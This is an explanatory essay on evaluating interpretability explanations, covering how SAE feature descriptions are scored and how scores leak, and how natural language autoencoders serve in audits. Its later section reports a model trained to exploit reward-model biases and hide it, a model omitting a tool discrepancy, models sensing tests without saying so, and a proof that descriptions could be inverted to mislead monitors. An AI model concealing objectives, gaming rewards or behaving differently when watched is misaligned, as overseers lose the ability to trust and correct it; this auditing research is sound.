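A scorer given only the label recognises all 20 active passages but wrongly accepts the ten passages of flawed code, so it scores 75 per cent. Adding the exception "but not flawed code without a comment about the flaw" lets the scorer reject all 20 inactive passages as well and score 100 per cent.

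One could replace the exception with a list of examples, "such as buffer overflows, SQL injection, cross-site scripting and hard-coded passwords". The list is about as long as the exception and every item is correct, but it doesn't cover comments, so the scorer makes the same ten mistakes. The list may even add mistakes. If four of the active passages concern some other kind of flaw and the scorer treats the list as complete, it will miss them.

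| Added to the label | Active passages recognised | Inactive passages rejected | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 75% |
| The exception | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 100% |
| The list, read as examples | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 75% |
| The list, read as complete | 16 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 65% |

The exception helps because it changes the scorer's answer on passages in the test. If all 20 inactive passages had been recipes and match reports, the label alone would have scored 100 per cent and the exception would have seemed unnecessary. A company should therefore draw its inactive passages from text like its own traffic. A coding assistant needs the exception because it regularly handles flawed code, but a recipe site could leave it out.

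Parkhamchuk and Payne found a feature that seemed to respond to the word "video", but sentences about music videos did not activate it. It turned out to concern recorded evidence, and adding a few words to narrow the description made it far more accurate. For another feature, the automatic explanation used 89 words to list markers for days of the week and ranges of times. The researchers needed only 14 words to describe the pattern as information about time in formal announcements of events. They called the longer version technically correct but impractical.

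A list of examples is useful when nobody has found what the examples have in common. One description of a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B names eight American towns, including Corvallis, Rolla and Orono. All eight are university towns, and a reader who notices this can predict that the neuron will be active on a ninth. The list is evidence for the shorter description "university towns", but someone still has to test whether the neuron is active on other university towns and inactive on towns without a university.

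### Finding the exceptions

An explainer can only write an exception if it knows about passages that nearly fit the description. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) finds such passages by choosing sentences that resemble activating ones but don't activate the feature. A description that is too broad will wrongly accept them. The paper also splits each explanation into components, to handle each of a feature's triggers separately, and uses a tree-based search to revise the explanation repeatedly. Both changes improved the explanations. The harder sentences exposed biases in existing methods, whose explanations tend to be too broad.

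A language model can also write the counterexamples. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to features that supposedly track a model's reasoning. Text that contains reasoning also contains words like "therefore", so a feature that is active on the words alone could mistakenly be labeled "reasoning".

### Structured patterns

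Semantic regexes, introduced earlier, express this kind of restriction in a fixed notation of symbols, lexemes, fields and contexts. Boggust and colleagues developed the notation by examining thousands of features and adding an element whenever a pattern recurred. The explainer receives a short definition of the notation, a few worked examples and the ten passages on which the feature is most active. It writes a brief explanation in prose and then the semantic regex.

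Their comparison with prose covered 100 features from every layer of three sets, one from GPT-2 and two from Gemma 2. On clarity, the patterns were at least as good as prose, within a margin of 5 per cent, for all three sets. On detection, the team could establish this only for GPT-2. Clarity is the score that drops when a description is too broad, so it makes sense that a notation designed to restrict descriptions scores well on it.

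The notation also makes descriptions more consistent. When Boggust and colleagues gave the explainer five different random samples of a feature's passages, it wrote exactly the same description 33.6 per cent of the time with patterns, compared with 12.2 per cent and 0 per cent for the two prose methods. Consistency helps an auditor searching through thousands of features. For example, two features in different layers of Gemma 2 both respond to the word "Advertisement". Their prose descriptions differ, but their patterns are identical, so a text search finds the duplicate.

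Because the patterns have a fixed form, counting their components also gives a rough measure of how much detail a feature needs. Boggust and colleagues wrote patterns for 1,000 features in each layer and found that the average number of components rose towards the later layers. Patterns there relied less on exact words and more on categories of meaning and combinations of elements. A label is therefore more likely to be enough for a feature near the model's input.

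Short patterns can still mislead. One feature is active on the names of famous musicians, such as Taylor Swift, and its pattern is the field "musician". A reader would wrongly expect it to be active on the word "guitarist". When a feature responds to many unrelated things, the pattern becomes a long chain of alternatives that is no easier to understand than a list.

### Several descriptions for one feature

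If a feature has several triggers, a single sentence must leave some out or become vague enough to cover them all. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) writes a separate description for each trigger of a neuron. GPT-4o first drafts explanations from the passages that activate the neuron most strongly, keeping every plausible clue. It then splits them into sentences that each state one condition. A clustering program groups sentences with similar meanings and keeps the most central sentence from each group.

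The system then refines each of these sentences for up to five rounds. In each round, GPT-4o generates eight new versions, and the system keeps the one with the highest simulation score. It produced about five final descriptions per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, and between two and three in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Refinement raised the average score by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested, for example from 0.54 to 0.62 in layer 9 of Gemma.

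The version without refinement also used several descriptions, so these figures measure the benefit of better wording, not of splitting. One of Liu and colleagues' examples is a reason for caution about splitting. For a neuron in layer 5 of Llama, the system wrote three drafts, split them into 16 sentences and reduced these to six descriptions. The first draft was entirely about calculation and words such as "compute". None of the six final descriptions mentions calculation, so either the draft was wrong or the system dropped a real trigger.

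Three of the six descriptions also overlap, since they all concern the symbol # or the start of a comment in code. One description mentions oddly placed double curly braces. In another of the paper's examples, the system puts double braces around activating words to show them to the explainer, so this description is probably partly about the system's own highlighting. It is specific and reads well, and a reader who had only the six sentences would have no reason to doubt it.

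Sometimes the separate descriptions are narrower and broader versions of the same trigger. The system gave the neuron with the eight university towns three descriptions: the word "Rolla", towns linked with notable institutions, and any populated place in the world. They predict different responses to the word "Paris", so a team would have to test such cases before using any of them. Several descriptions are worth having when each covers passages that the others miss and someone has checked each one separately.

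### Agents that run their own tests

An agent can do this checking while it writes. Parkhamchuk and Payne built such an agent after examining 50 descriptions from Delphi, a widely used library by the research group EleutherAI that writes each description in one go. They judged 19 inadequate. Of these, seven got the feature's boundaries wrong, two were factually wrong, three were unclear or too wordy, and seven missed that the feature was better explained by its effect on the model's output.

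Their agent starts by collecting examples that activate the feature strongly or weakly, and the words that the feature makes the model more likely to produce. It forms a hypothesis and tests it by writing sentences that should or should not activate the feature. These include pairs that differ only in the supposed trigger, and sentences meant to disprove the hypothesis. The agent can also steer the feature. It then scores its description, revises it and tries again.

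This costs between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. At the price that Paulo and colleagues gave for one-shot explanations, a fiftieth of a cent each, the agent is roughly 2,000 to 8,500 times as expensive. The researchers compared its work on 27 features with Delphi's, and with explanations by human experts who had access to similar tools:

| Writer | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi, in one go | 85.1% | 78.8% |
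| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% |

On average, the agent's tests did not improve these scores. The agent did correct some errors. For instance, Delphi had described one feature as responding to the preposition "on", and the agent found that it responds to nouns related to television. But the agent also wasted much of its effort. On another feature, it tested four theories, then rephrased its description 45 times without running any further tests, and gained 2 percentage points. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger model might use the tools better.

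How well an explanation can predict activity depends partly on the feature. For five of the 27 features, a single token accounted for at least half of the total activation, and the best explanation of each scored 91.6 per cent on average, so a label may be enough for features like these. For another five, no token accounted for as much as a tenth of the activation, and even the best explanations averaged only 76.7 per cent.

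The experts' low scores are harder to interpret. The experts tried to cover weak activations, edge cases and effects on the output, so their explanations contained more of the detail that an engineer might want. For one feature, Delphi's explanation was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5 per cent on detection. The expert's explanation, that the feature is active on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date", scored 59 per cent. Parkhamchuk and Payne believe that the experts' explanations were more accurate and that the scorer, another copy of Claude Haiku 4.5, couldn't apply the qualifications in them. An engineer who needs to know about "to date" would be better off with the expert's version, provided that the person or model using it can make correct predictions from it.

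## Testing whether a score comes from what the description says

The human experts' explanations probably scored badly because the scorer couldn't apply the qualifications in them. But a scorer, or even a simple rule, can also get a high score without using the description at all. Before relying on a scored description, an engineer needs to know how much of the score depends on what the description says, and how much the score would change in a repeat test.

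### How test passages give away the answer

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for rules of this kind in public test data. The main set came from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features with descriptions and scores. Chen took 500 random features of an SAE for GPT-2 small and the 1,001 fuzzing tests the site had stored for them.

In a typical test, the scorer reads the description and 25 short passages with some tokens marked. The feature is active on 20 of the passages and inactive on the other five. In each active passage, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 times the passage's highest. Inactive passages have no activations, so in each one the software marks random tokens, as many as the average number of active tokens in the active passages, rounded up.

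That count includes weakly active tokens, which fall below the 0.3 threshold. Suppose the invented "software vulnerabilities" feature has activations of 8, 5, 2 and 1 on four words of each active passage. The threshold is 2.4, so the software marks two words in each active passage. But it counts four active words, so it puts four marks in every inactive passage. Anyone can tell the two kinds of passage apart by counting marks, without reading the description or the text.

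In the stored tests, inactive passages carried 3.6 marks on average and active ones 1.9. Neuronpedia hadn't stored the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the scoring code. A rule that answers "active" whenever the number of marks differs from the fixed number was right about every inactive passage and about 94 per cent of the active ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of those two shares, was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions.

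The comparison favors the rule somewhat, because Chen gave the rule the fixed number for each test. A version that had to infer the number from the marks scored 0.902 on 500 new features, against 0.844 for the language models. Another 27 tests, on Gemma 2 features, provided too little data to show whether this version beat the language models.

In other test sets, token position helps predict the answer without the description. The current version of Delphi always marks the 25th of 32 tokens in an inactive passage, and a rule that checks only that token scores 0.978. Neuronpedia cuts its GPT-2 passages around the strongest activation, so 91.3 per cent of the active passages peak on the ninth of 17 tokens. In a simulation test on those passages, predicting activity only on the middle token gives a correlation of 0.732.

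A score of 0.838 is poor evidence for a description when a rule that ignores the description gets 0.969 on the same passages. This doesn't prove that the language models relied on the marks. When Chen gave Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scorers, the same passages with marks that no longer differed, its score changed by only 0.001, so it evidently wasn't counting them. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted active passages 24 percentage points less often when the middle token had no mark. It may have used the mark's position, or those passages may be harder to judge.

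### Two comparisons for every score

Chen proposes reporting each score beside the best rule that ignores the description, and repeating the test with a shuffled description, one that belongs to another feature. Let *f* be the scorer, *e* the real description, *e*′ the shuffled one, and *G* a set of rules, chosen in advance, that use only the way the test was built. The score counts as evidence about the description only if

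score(*f*, *e*) > max score(*g*) for *g* in *G*, and score(*f*, *e*′) ≤ max score(*g*) for *g* in *G*

The first condition controls for cues like the marks, and the second for a scorer that does well for some other reason, such as spotting which passages look unusual. A detection test on 50 features, using passages without marks, illustrates the second condition. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among listed answers instead of generating text. Its balanced accuracy was 0.803 with the real descriptions and 0.504 with shuffled ones, so nearly all of its advantage over guessing came from the descriptions.

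Test designers can also remove the cues. A rule that looks only at the marks can have a balanced accuracy of at most

½ (1 + *D*)

where *D* is the total variation distance between the marks on active and inactive passages. This is the largest difference, over all groups of mark patterns, in how often the two kinds of passage fall into the group. For the number of marks in the stored tests, *D* was about 0.94, which gives the rule's 0.97. If the designer copies the marks for inactive passages from active ones, *D* is zero and every such rule scores 0.5. With marks chosen in this way, Chen's counting rule fell to 0.499.

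For simulation, Chen built new 64-token passages, cut so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere, and added random passages. Predicting activity in the middle of each passage now gave a correlation of 0.003. Over 49 features, Jev's mean correlation was 0.331 with the real description and 0.013 with a shuffled one. For an open model with 8 billion parameters, the correlations were 0.194 with the real description and 0.019 with a shuffled one.

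Chen also compared Jev with a predictor that knew each passage's true average activation but nothing about individual words, which scored 0.166. Jev must therefore have used the descriptions to find the right words and not just the right passages, although its lead over this predictor was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Jev's correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about 11 per cent of the variance in activation. The descriptions contain information about the feature, but an engineer who needs to know when it will exceed an alarm threshold would still have to measure its activation.

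### Score levels and rankings

Jev's average was 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages, compared with 0.331 on the new ones. Chen tested separately the effects of passage length and of centring the cue in the passage. Jev scored 0.084 higher on passages of 17 tokens than on passages of 64, and centring made almost no difference. The difference between a score of 0.5 in one paper and 0.4 in another may therefore be due entirely to shorter passages in the first.

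Rankings may be safer to rely on than the scores themselves. Jev ranked the 49 features similarly on the two sets of passages, with a rank correlation of 0.732, and Chen doesn't claim that any published ranking of features or SAEs is wrong. This is weak reassurance, though, because nobody knows whether the check would detect a distorted ranking. Chen planted an artificial cue to test this, but the cue raised the scores without changing their order much.

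### How much scores change between tests

A score that passes both comparisons can still be unreliable. Van der Ben and colleagues measured whether a feature keeps its score when someone changes a detail of the test. Their measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Here σ²_between is the variance between features, and σ²_within is the variance between repeated scores of the same feature. If σ²_between is 0.01 and σ²_within is 0.03, the ICC is 0.25, so a quarter of the variation in scores reflects stable differences between features. By convention, an ICC of at least 0.75 is good and one below 0.5 is poor. Estimates can be slightly below zero when scores vary no more between features than between repeated scorings of the same feature.

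The team varied the sample of passages (five draws of ten from the 100 strongest), the corpus the passages came from, the explainer, and the wording of the description. In each cell, the first figure is for Pythia-160M and the second is for Apertus-8B.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
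| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a description changes the fuzzing score but has little effect on the other three, so those three mostly respond to meaning. However, the same model wrote the paraphrases and scored them, which may make the scores look steadier than they are. Drawing a new sample of passages changes almost all of the scores. For one Pythia feature, five samples led to nearly identical descriptions, all about algebraic equations, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.177 to 0.729. Scores also varied between corpora. Some of that variation is legitimate, because a feature that responds to encyclopedia entries may respond little to code, but that can't explain why scores disagreed between two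 corpora of general web text.

The figures for new samples may be somewhat too pessimistic. The average simulation scores of the five samples were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus. Two unrelated models are unlikely to produce the same pattern by chance, so the samples probably differed in some systematic way, perhaps because the team reused the same random seeds. The ICC counts this difference as noise. But a shift that affected all features equally would not change their ranking, and the rankings were unstable too.

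Suppose an auditor scores 240 features and studies only the ten clearest. Two random lists of ten would share 0.4 features on average. When van der Ben and colleagues drew new passages, the old and new top tens by simulation score overlapped about as little as random lists in both models. By detection score, the overlap was about twice the random level on Pythia, still less than one feature, and no better than random on Apertus. When they only reworded the descriptions, nine of Pythia's top ten by detection score stayed on the list.

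A list of the ten clearest features from a single test is therefore mostly a list of features that happened to get easy passages. Averaging several tests helps. According to the Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result about repeated measurements, averaging *k* tests raises the ICC to

*k* × ICC / (1 + (*k* − 1) × ICC)

Detection has an ICC of 0.18 on Pythia, so an auditor would need about 14 samples to reach 0.75. On Apertus, the auditor would need about 40.

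### Random networks and random directions

A description can be true and score reliably without capturing anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, trained SAEs on the resulting activations and had a language model describe the features. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the fuzzing scores were close to those for the trained version. The gap was wider for small models. The test can still give low scores, which fell to near chance when the team fed the trained model random noise in place of its usual vector for each token.

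The features of random networks seem to be real but simple. A random network still turns each token into its own distinctive vector, so an SAE can find features that are active on one particular word, and a language model can easily describe them. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ₜ log₂ *p*ₜ

where *p*ₜ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token *t*. A feature that is active on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose towards the later layers, as one would expect if features there were more abstract. In random networks it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

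Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and restricted the SAE instead. In one version, they started every decoder direction at random and let it turn at most about 37 degrees. A language model described 200 features from this SAE and 200 from an ordinary one, then used the descriptions to tell passages that activate a feature from random ones. Its accuracy was 0.88 for the restricted SAE and 0.90 for the ordinary one. This was a single run, so the 0.02 difference could easily be noise.

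The restricted SAE could still adjust its encoder, which determines when a feature is active. This helps explain the result, because a description of when a feature is active can be accurate even if the model does not use the feature's direction. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder at random, only about 30 per cent of features scored above 0.7. They present their results as a criticism of the scores, not as a judgment of SAEs.

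How much these baselines matter depends on the decision. A company that uses a feature to sort requests only needs the description to predict the feature's activity on its traffic, so a feature that detects a single word may be enough. But an auditor can't use the description of a "deception" feature as evidence that a model has learned to deceive if the same model with random weights yields equally well-described features for the same words.

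### Scoring features without a description

A low score can mean that the description is bad or that the feature has no clear pattern to describe. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, separate these causes by testing the feature without a description. In their intruder test, a person or a language model reads five passages, four that activate the feature and one that doesn't, and tries to pick the odd one out. Guessing succeeds 20 per cent of the time.

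Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 105 features from a small language model. They averaged 64 per cent, and 78 per cent when the four passages came from the strongest tenth of activations. They scored above 80 per cent on a third of the features and below 30 per cent on about one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores tended to be lower than the human scores and had a rank correlation of 0.83 with them. Another method, which needs less compute, uses a small model to turn passages into vectors and checks whether a feature's active passages lie close together. Its scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the human scores.

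The intruder test can show whether a longer description is worth attempting. If people can find the intruder but a scorer using the description does badly, the pattern exists and the description misses it, so a better or longer description may help. If nobody can find the intruder, there may be no pattern to describe. The test can't show whether a particular description is right, so it complements the other scores.

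In the intruder test, Paulo and Belrose also highlight the active tokens in the four passages and random tokens in the intruder. They highlight as many tokens in the intruder as the average for the four passages, rounded down. This is better than Neuronpedia's method, but the patterns of highlighting can still differ. If active tokens tend to be next to each other and random ones are scattered, a scorer could still identify the intruder from the highlighting.

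A score that agrees well with human judgments may not be stable. In Paulo and Belrose's data, fuzzing had a correlation of 0.77 with the human intruder scores, compared with 0.48 for detection. However, van der Ben and colleagues found that detection was the most stable score and fuzzing was unreliable. The two teams studied different models and set up their tests differently, so neither result is enough to decide which score to use.

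### How large a gain has to be

Longer descriptions usually bring small gains, such as the 2.9 points in Zhang and Wang's ranking test. Scores can vary by similar amounts even when the method of writing descriptions stays the same. Across van der Ben and colleagues' five samples, Pythia's average detection score ranged from 0.611 to 0.629, a spread of 1.8 points. An apparent gain of one or two points from a longer description could therefore be due to chance differences between samples.

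Comparisons between SAEs have the same problem. Paulo and colleagues reported median fuzzing scores of 0.76 for a large SAE and 0.73 for a smaller one, both for Gemma 2 9B. When Chen used Llama 3.1 70B to score just under 200 features from each, the larger SAE scored 2.5 points lower, a difference within the margin of error.

For a single feature, the noise is much greater. A detection test with ten active and ten inactive passages moves in steps of 5 points, so it can't even register a gain of 2. If a scorer is right 80 per cent of the time, the standard error of its score on 20 independent passages is

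√(0.8 × 0.2 / 20) ≈ 0.09

or 9 points. The difference between two descriptions tested on separate samples has a standard error of about 12.6 points. For a 2-point average gain to be twice its standard error, a team would have to test about 160 features, and for a 1-point gain about 640. Testing both descriptions on the same passages needs fewer, because a hard passage then affects both.

### A checking procedure

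Before relying on a score, or on a gain from a longer description, an engineer can take these steps:

1. Write down the smallest gain that would change the decision.
2. Run an intruder test. If the result is close to 20 per cent, look for a better feature before writing a longer description.
3. Cut the test passages at random points, and take the inactive ones from the kind of text the feature will face in use. If the test uses marks, copy those on inactive passages from active ones.
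4. On the same passages, score the description, a description of another feature, and several rules that ignore descriptions. Disregard the score if the best rule matches it or if the wrong description beats that rule.
5. Repeat the test on at least five new samples. Van der Ben and colleagues advise caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or if the top features overlap less than twice as much as random lists.
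6. Test the short and long descriptions on the same passages. Keep the long one if its advantage recurs across samples and is at least as large as the gain in step 1.
7. If the decision depends on what the model has learned, repeat the test on the same model with random weights.

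## Reading long descriptions of a model's internal state during an audit

Auditors often start from a single odd event rather than a feature. For example, a model answers an English question in Russian, and they want to know what its internal state contained just before. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes one activation in several short paragraphs. These give far more detail than a feature description, but much of it is false.

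### From an activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at Anthropic, build an NLA from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt to describe an activation, with the activation inserted in place of one token. It writes four or five short passages. The second copy, the reconstructor, estimates the activation from this text alone. The activations come from a single layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model, and the researchers scale each one to length 1.

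Training reduces the average squared distance between the original activation *h* and the rebuilt one *ĥ*:

*L* = E[‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²]

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − *L* / E[‖*h* − *h̄*‖²]

where *h̄* is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, its FVE is 0.70.

Copies of the model can't do this job without further training. They have never processed an activation in place of a word, so the verbalizer writes nonsense. The team therefore gave both copies some initial training. Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and listed the four or five things a language model would most need to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to write these lists from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the lists. This training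 gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

The two copies then trained together, the reconstructor by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer received a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation came to the original, and a penalty kept its writing close to the style of the warm start. The finished NLAs, for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

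Each description has fewer than 500 tokens. Training includes activations from longer passages, so the verbalizer can't succeed simply by copying the whole input. But the loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became gibberish while the FVE kept rising.

### What the extra detail contains

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues altered descriptions before the reconstructor read them, to find out what it relies on. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its passages or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the information seems to lie in the meaning and not in a code hidden in the wording. Compressing the description to two or three sentences lowered the FVE a great deal, so a short summary loses information about the activation that the long text carries. A person may not be able to use that information,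 though. Removing contradictory statements, which can't all be true, also lowered the FVE substantially.

Many of the specific statements are confabulations, or plausible but false statements. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention. A false name like this can still help the reconstructor because it points to roughly the right subject. When the researchers deleted statements one at a time, deleting a true statement hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false statement related to the passage hurt more than deleting an unrelated false one. Both trends were noisy.

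Statements about themes, such as "Korean dynastic history", were true more often than statements about names or quotations. With further training, the FVE rose but the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat.

NLAs for open models look worse. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four that Anthropic had released. The source text contradicted or failed to support between 76 and 93 per cent of their statements, which took up more than half of the tokens. In three NLAs that the team trained, the share of contradicted or unsupported statements rose as reconstruction improved. These figures may overstate the errors, because the source text can't support statements about the model's own reasoning even when they are true. A language model that read only the descriptions still answered questions about the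 source, such as its topic or sentiment, with 79 to 86 per cent accuracy, so a reader can evidently get the theme right even when most of the statements are unsupported by the source or contradicted by it.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested how much the reconstructor relies on specific details by replacing single statements in an NLA's text with false ones. Replacing a statement noticeably changed the rebuilt activation for only about 2 per cent of 1,517 specific statements. The test isn't very sensitive, so the true share is probably higher, but the verbalizer seems to receive little reward for getting a name or number right.

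Researchers can reward truth directly. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had a language model check each description against the source text and likely continuations of it, and added the verdict to the reward. Using this reward throughout training led the verbalizer to make fewer false statements, mainly by becoming vague. For a notice about a Korean language programme that offered Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary NLA placed the event at UC Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. The one trained for truth described an "academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university setting", which is less likely to be false but tells an auditor less. Applying the extra reward only for a short final phase made statements about the source substantially more accurate with little added vagueness.

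Repetition also helps separate true statements from false ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated a separate description for each of the last ten tokens of a text and found that a statement in the final token's description was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of earlier tokens. But an auditor should discount words that the verbalizer uses regardless of what it is describing. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a group of fine-tuned models, each associated with a particular word. "Book" appeared in 40 per cent of the descriptions of models associated with other words.

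### What auditors have found

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka", the first plausible cue in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne". They then counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language in five transcripts, each with a different reply language. The reply language appeared well before the reply began, and mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. They suspected faulty training examples, in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply was still in the original language, and later found such examples in the data.

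In another investigation, the user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. According to the NLA, the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question and relied on that result. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributes to an output, supported this account. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone.

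It isn't clear that these investigations needed an NLA. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) described the odd behaviours to two older Claude models without giving the causes, and asked for five hypotheses each time. For both of these cases, and for two others from Anthropic's paper, the first three guesses included the published cause in at least six attempts out of ten. An auditor would still have to find out which guess is right, but could draw up the list without looking inside the model.

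NLAs have a clearer advantage when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Such a model may behave better in safety tests than it would in ordinary use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses, had the NLA describe them, and counted the response as showing awareness of being tested if a grading model found a sign of it in any of the 50 descriptions. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97 per cent of 186 descriptions. By this measure, Opus 4.6 showed awareness in more than 5 per cent of its responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten it never voiced any suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, gives rates of 16 per cent for a test of destructive coding, 26 per cent for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1 per cent for real conversations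 on claude.ai.

The researchers chose the 5 per cent threshold because the measure flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions, or 4 per cent. Two cases are too few to estimate the noise level precisely, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 14 per cent. The measure also flags a response if any one of 50 descriptions triggers it, so small error rates add up. If each description had a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the measure would wrongly flag about 5 per cent of responses. The rates of 16 and 26 per cent are therefore much better evidence than a rate just over 5 per cent.

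The measure moved as expected. Steering the model towards awareness of being tested raised the measure on all six evaluations tried, and steering away lowered it. In a further test, rewriting prompts to seem more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations. These results do not make it a measure of how strongly the model suspects a test, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend it only for comparisons.

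The hardest audit concerned a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. Its developers first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases of reward models, which score replies during training. The developers then taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal this. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because, according to the study, reward models gave such recipes higher scores. The auditor, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded if it discovered that the model had learned that its habits exploited errors in reward models.

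Without access to the training data, auditors succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 per cent of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. SAE features pointed to individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but not to their common cause. A longer description of the chocolate feature wouldn't have helped, since the SAE apparently had no clear feature for the idea that connected the quirks. NLA descriptions sometimes named that idea, most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn.

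Both tools learned from generic text, but the NLA had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers built it from a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained what the model had learned about the fictional study. Real auditors could do the same with a model they had access to. The choice of layer also mattered, because NLAs trained on a later layer named individual biases but not their cause. NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of quirks that auditors found. An auditor who could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, did well without an NLA.

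### The identification objection

In October 2026, two philosophers questioned whether text of this kind explains anything. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give the example of a description that makes two claims about a state. One is that apologetic words such as "sorry" activate it, which is enough to identify the state. The other is that the model is using it to break bad news gently. This second claim is about what the state does, and that is usually what an auditor wants to know. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

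1. A description explains a model's behaviour only if the role it gives to a state is the role that the state really plays.
2. Text can identify a state without giving its role correctly, just as a witness can describe a suspect accurately and be wrong about what the suspect did.
3. The reconstruction score depends only on how close the rebuilt activation is to the original.
4. A false account of the state's role can therefore score as well as a true one, if its words lead the reconstructor to the same place.
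5. So a good score is not evidence that the account is true, and the evidence has to come from an independent test.
6. For hidden objectives, deception and unspoken suspicion, auditors of a real model usually have no ground truth to test the account against.

If all of this is right, an NLA's account remains an untested hypothesis in exactly the cases for which auditors most want one.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves a version of the claim about the score. Suppose someone swaps the words "rewarded" and "penalised" in every description and has the reconstructor swap them back before rebuilding the activations. The rebuilt activations and their scores stay the same, but a person who takes the descriptions at face value will get the facts backwards. The warm start makes such a wholesale swap unlikely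 in practice, but the proof shows that no score, however high, can rule it out.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed the outcome*, Sood tested the objection on two released NLAs. Sood asked the models survey questions with and without pressure towards a particular answer. From the descriptions, Sood could recover which answer the model gave, with an AUROC of at least 0.98, and, less reliably, which way the pressure pushed. Sood could barely tell from them whether the pressure had changed the answer, with an AUROC of at most 0.60, where guessing gives 0.5. A simple probe trained on the same activations did better, so the activations contained some of the information missing from the descriptions.

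Sood also took 200 descriptions from each NLA and added a sentence about whether the user's opinion had influenced the model. The true sentence helped the reconstructor no more than its negation did. Šekrst and Geld's argument predicts this result, although the reconstructor may ignore sentences so unlike those it saw in training.

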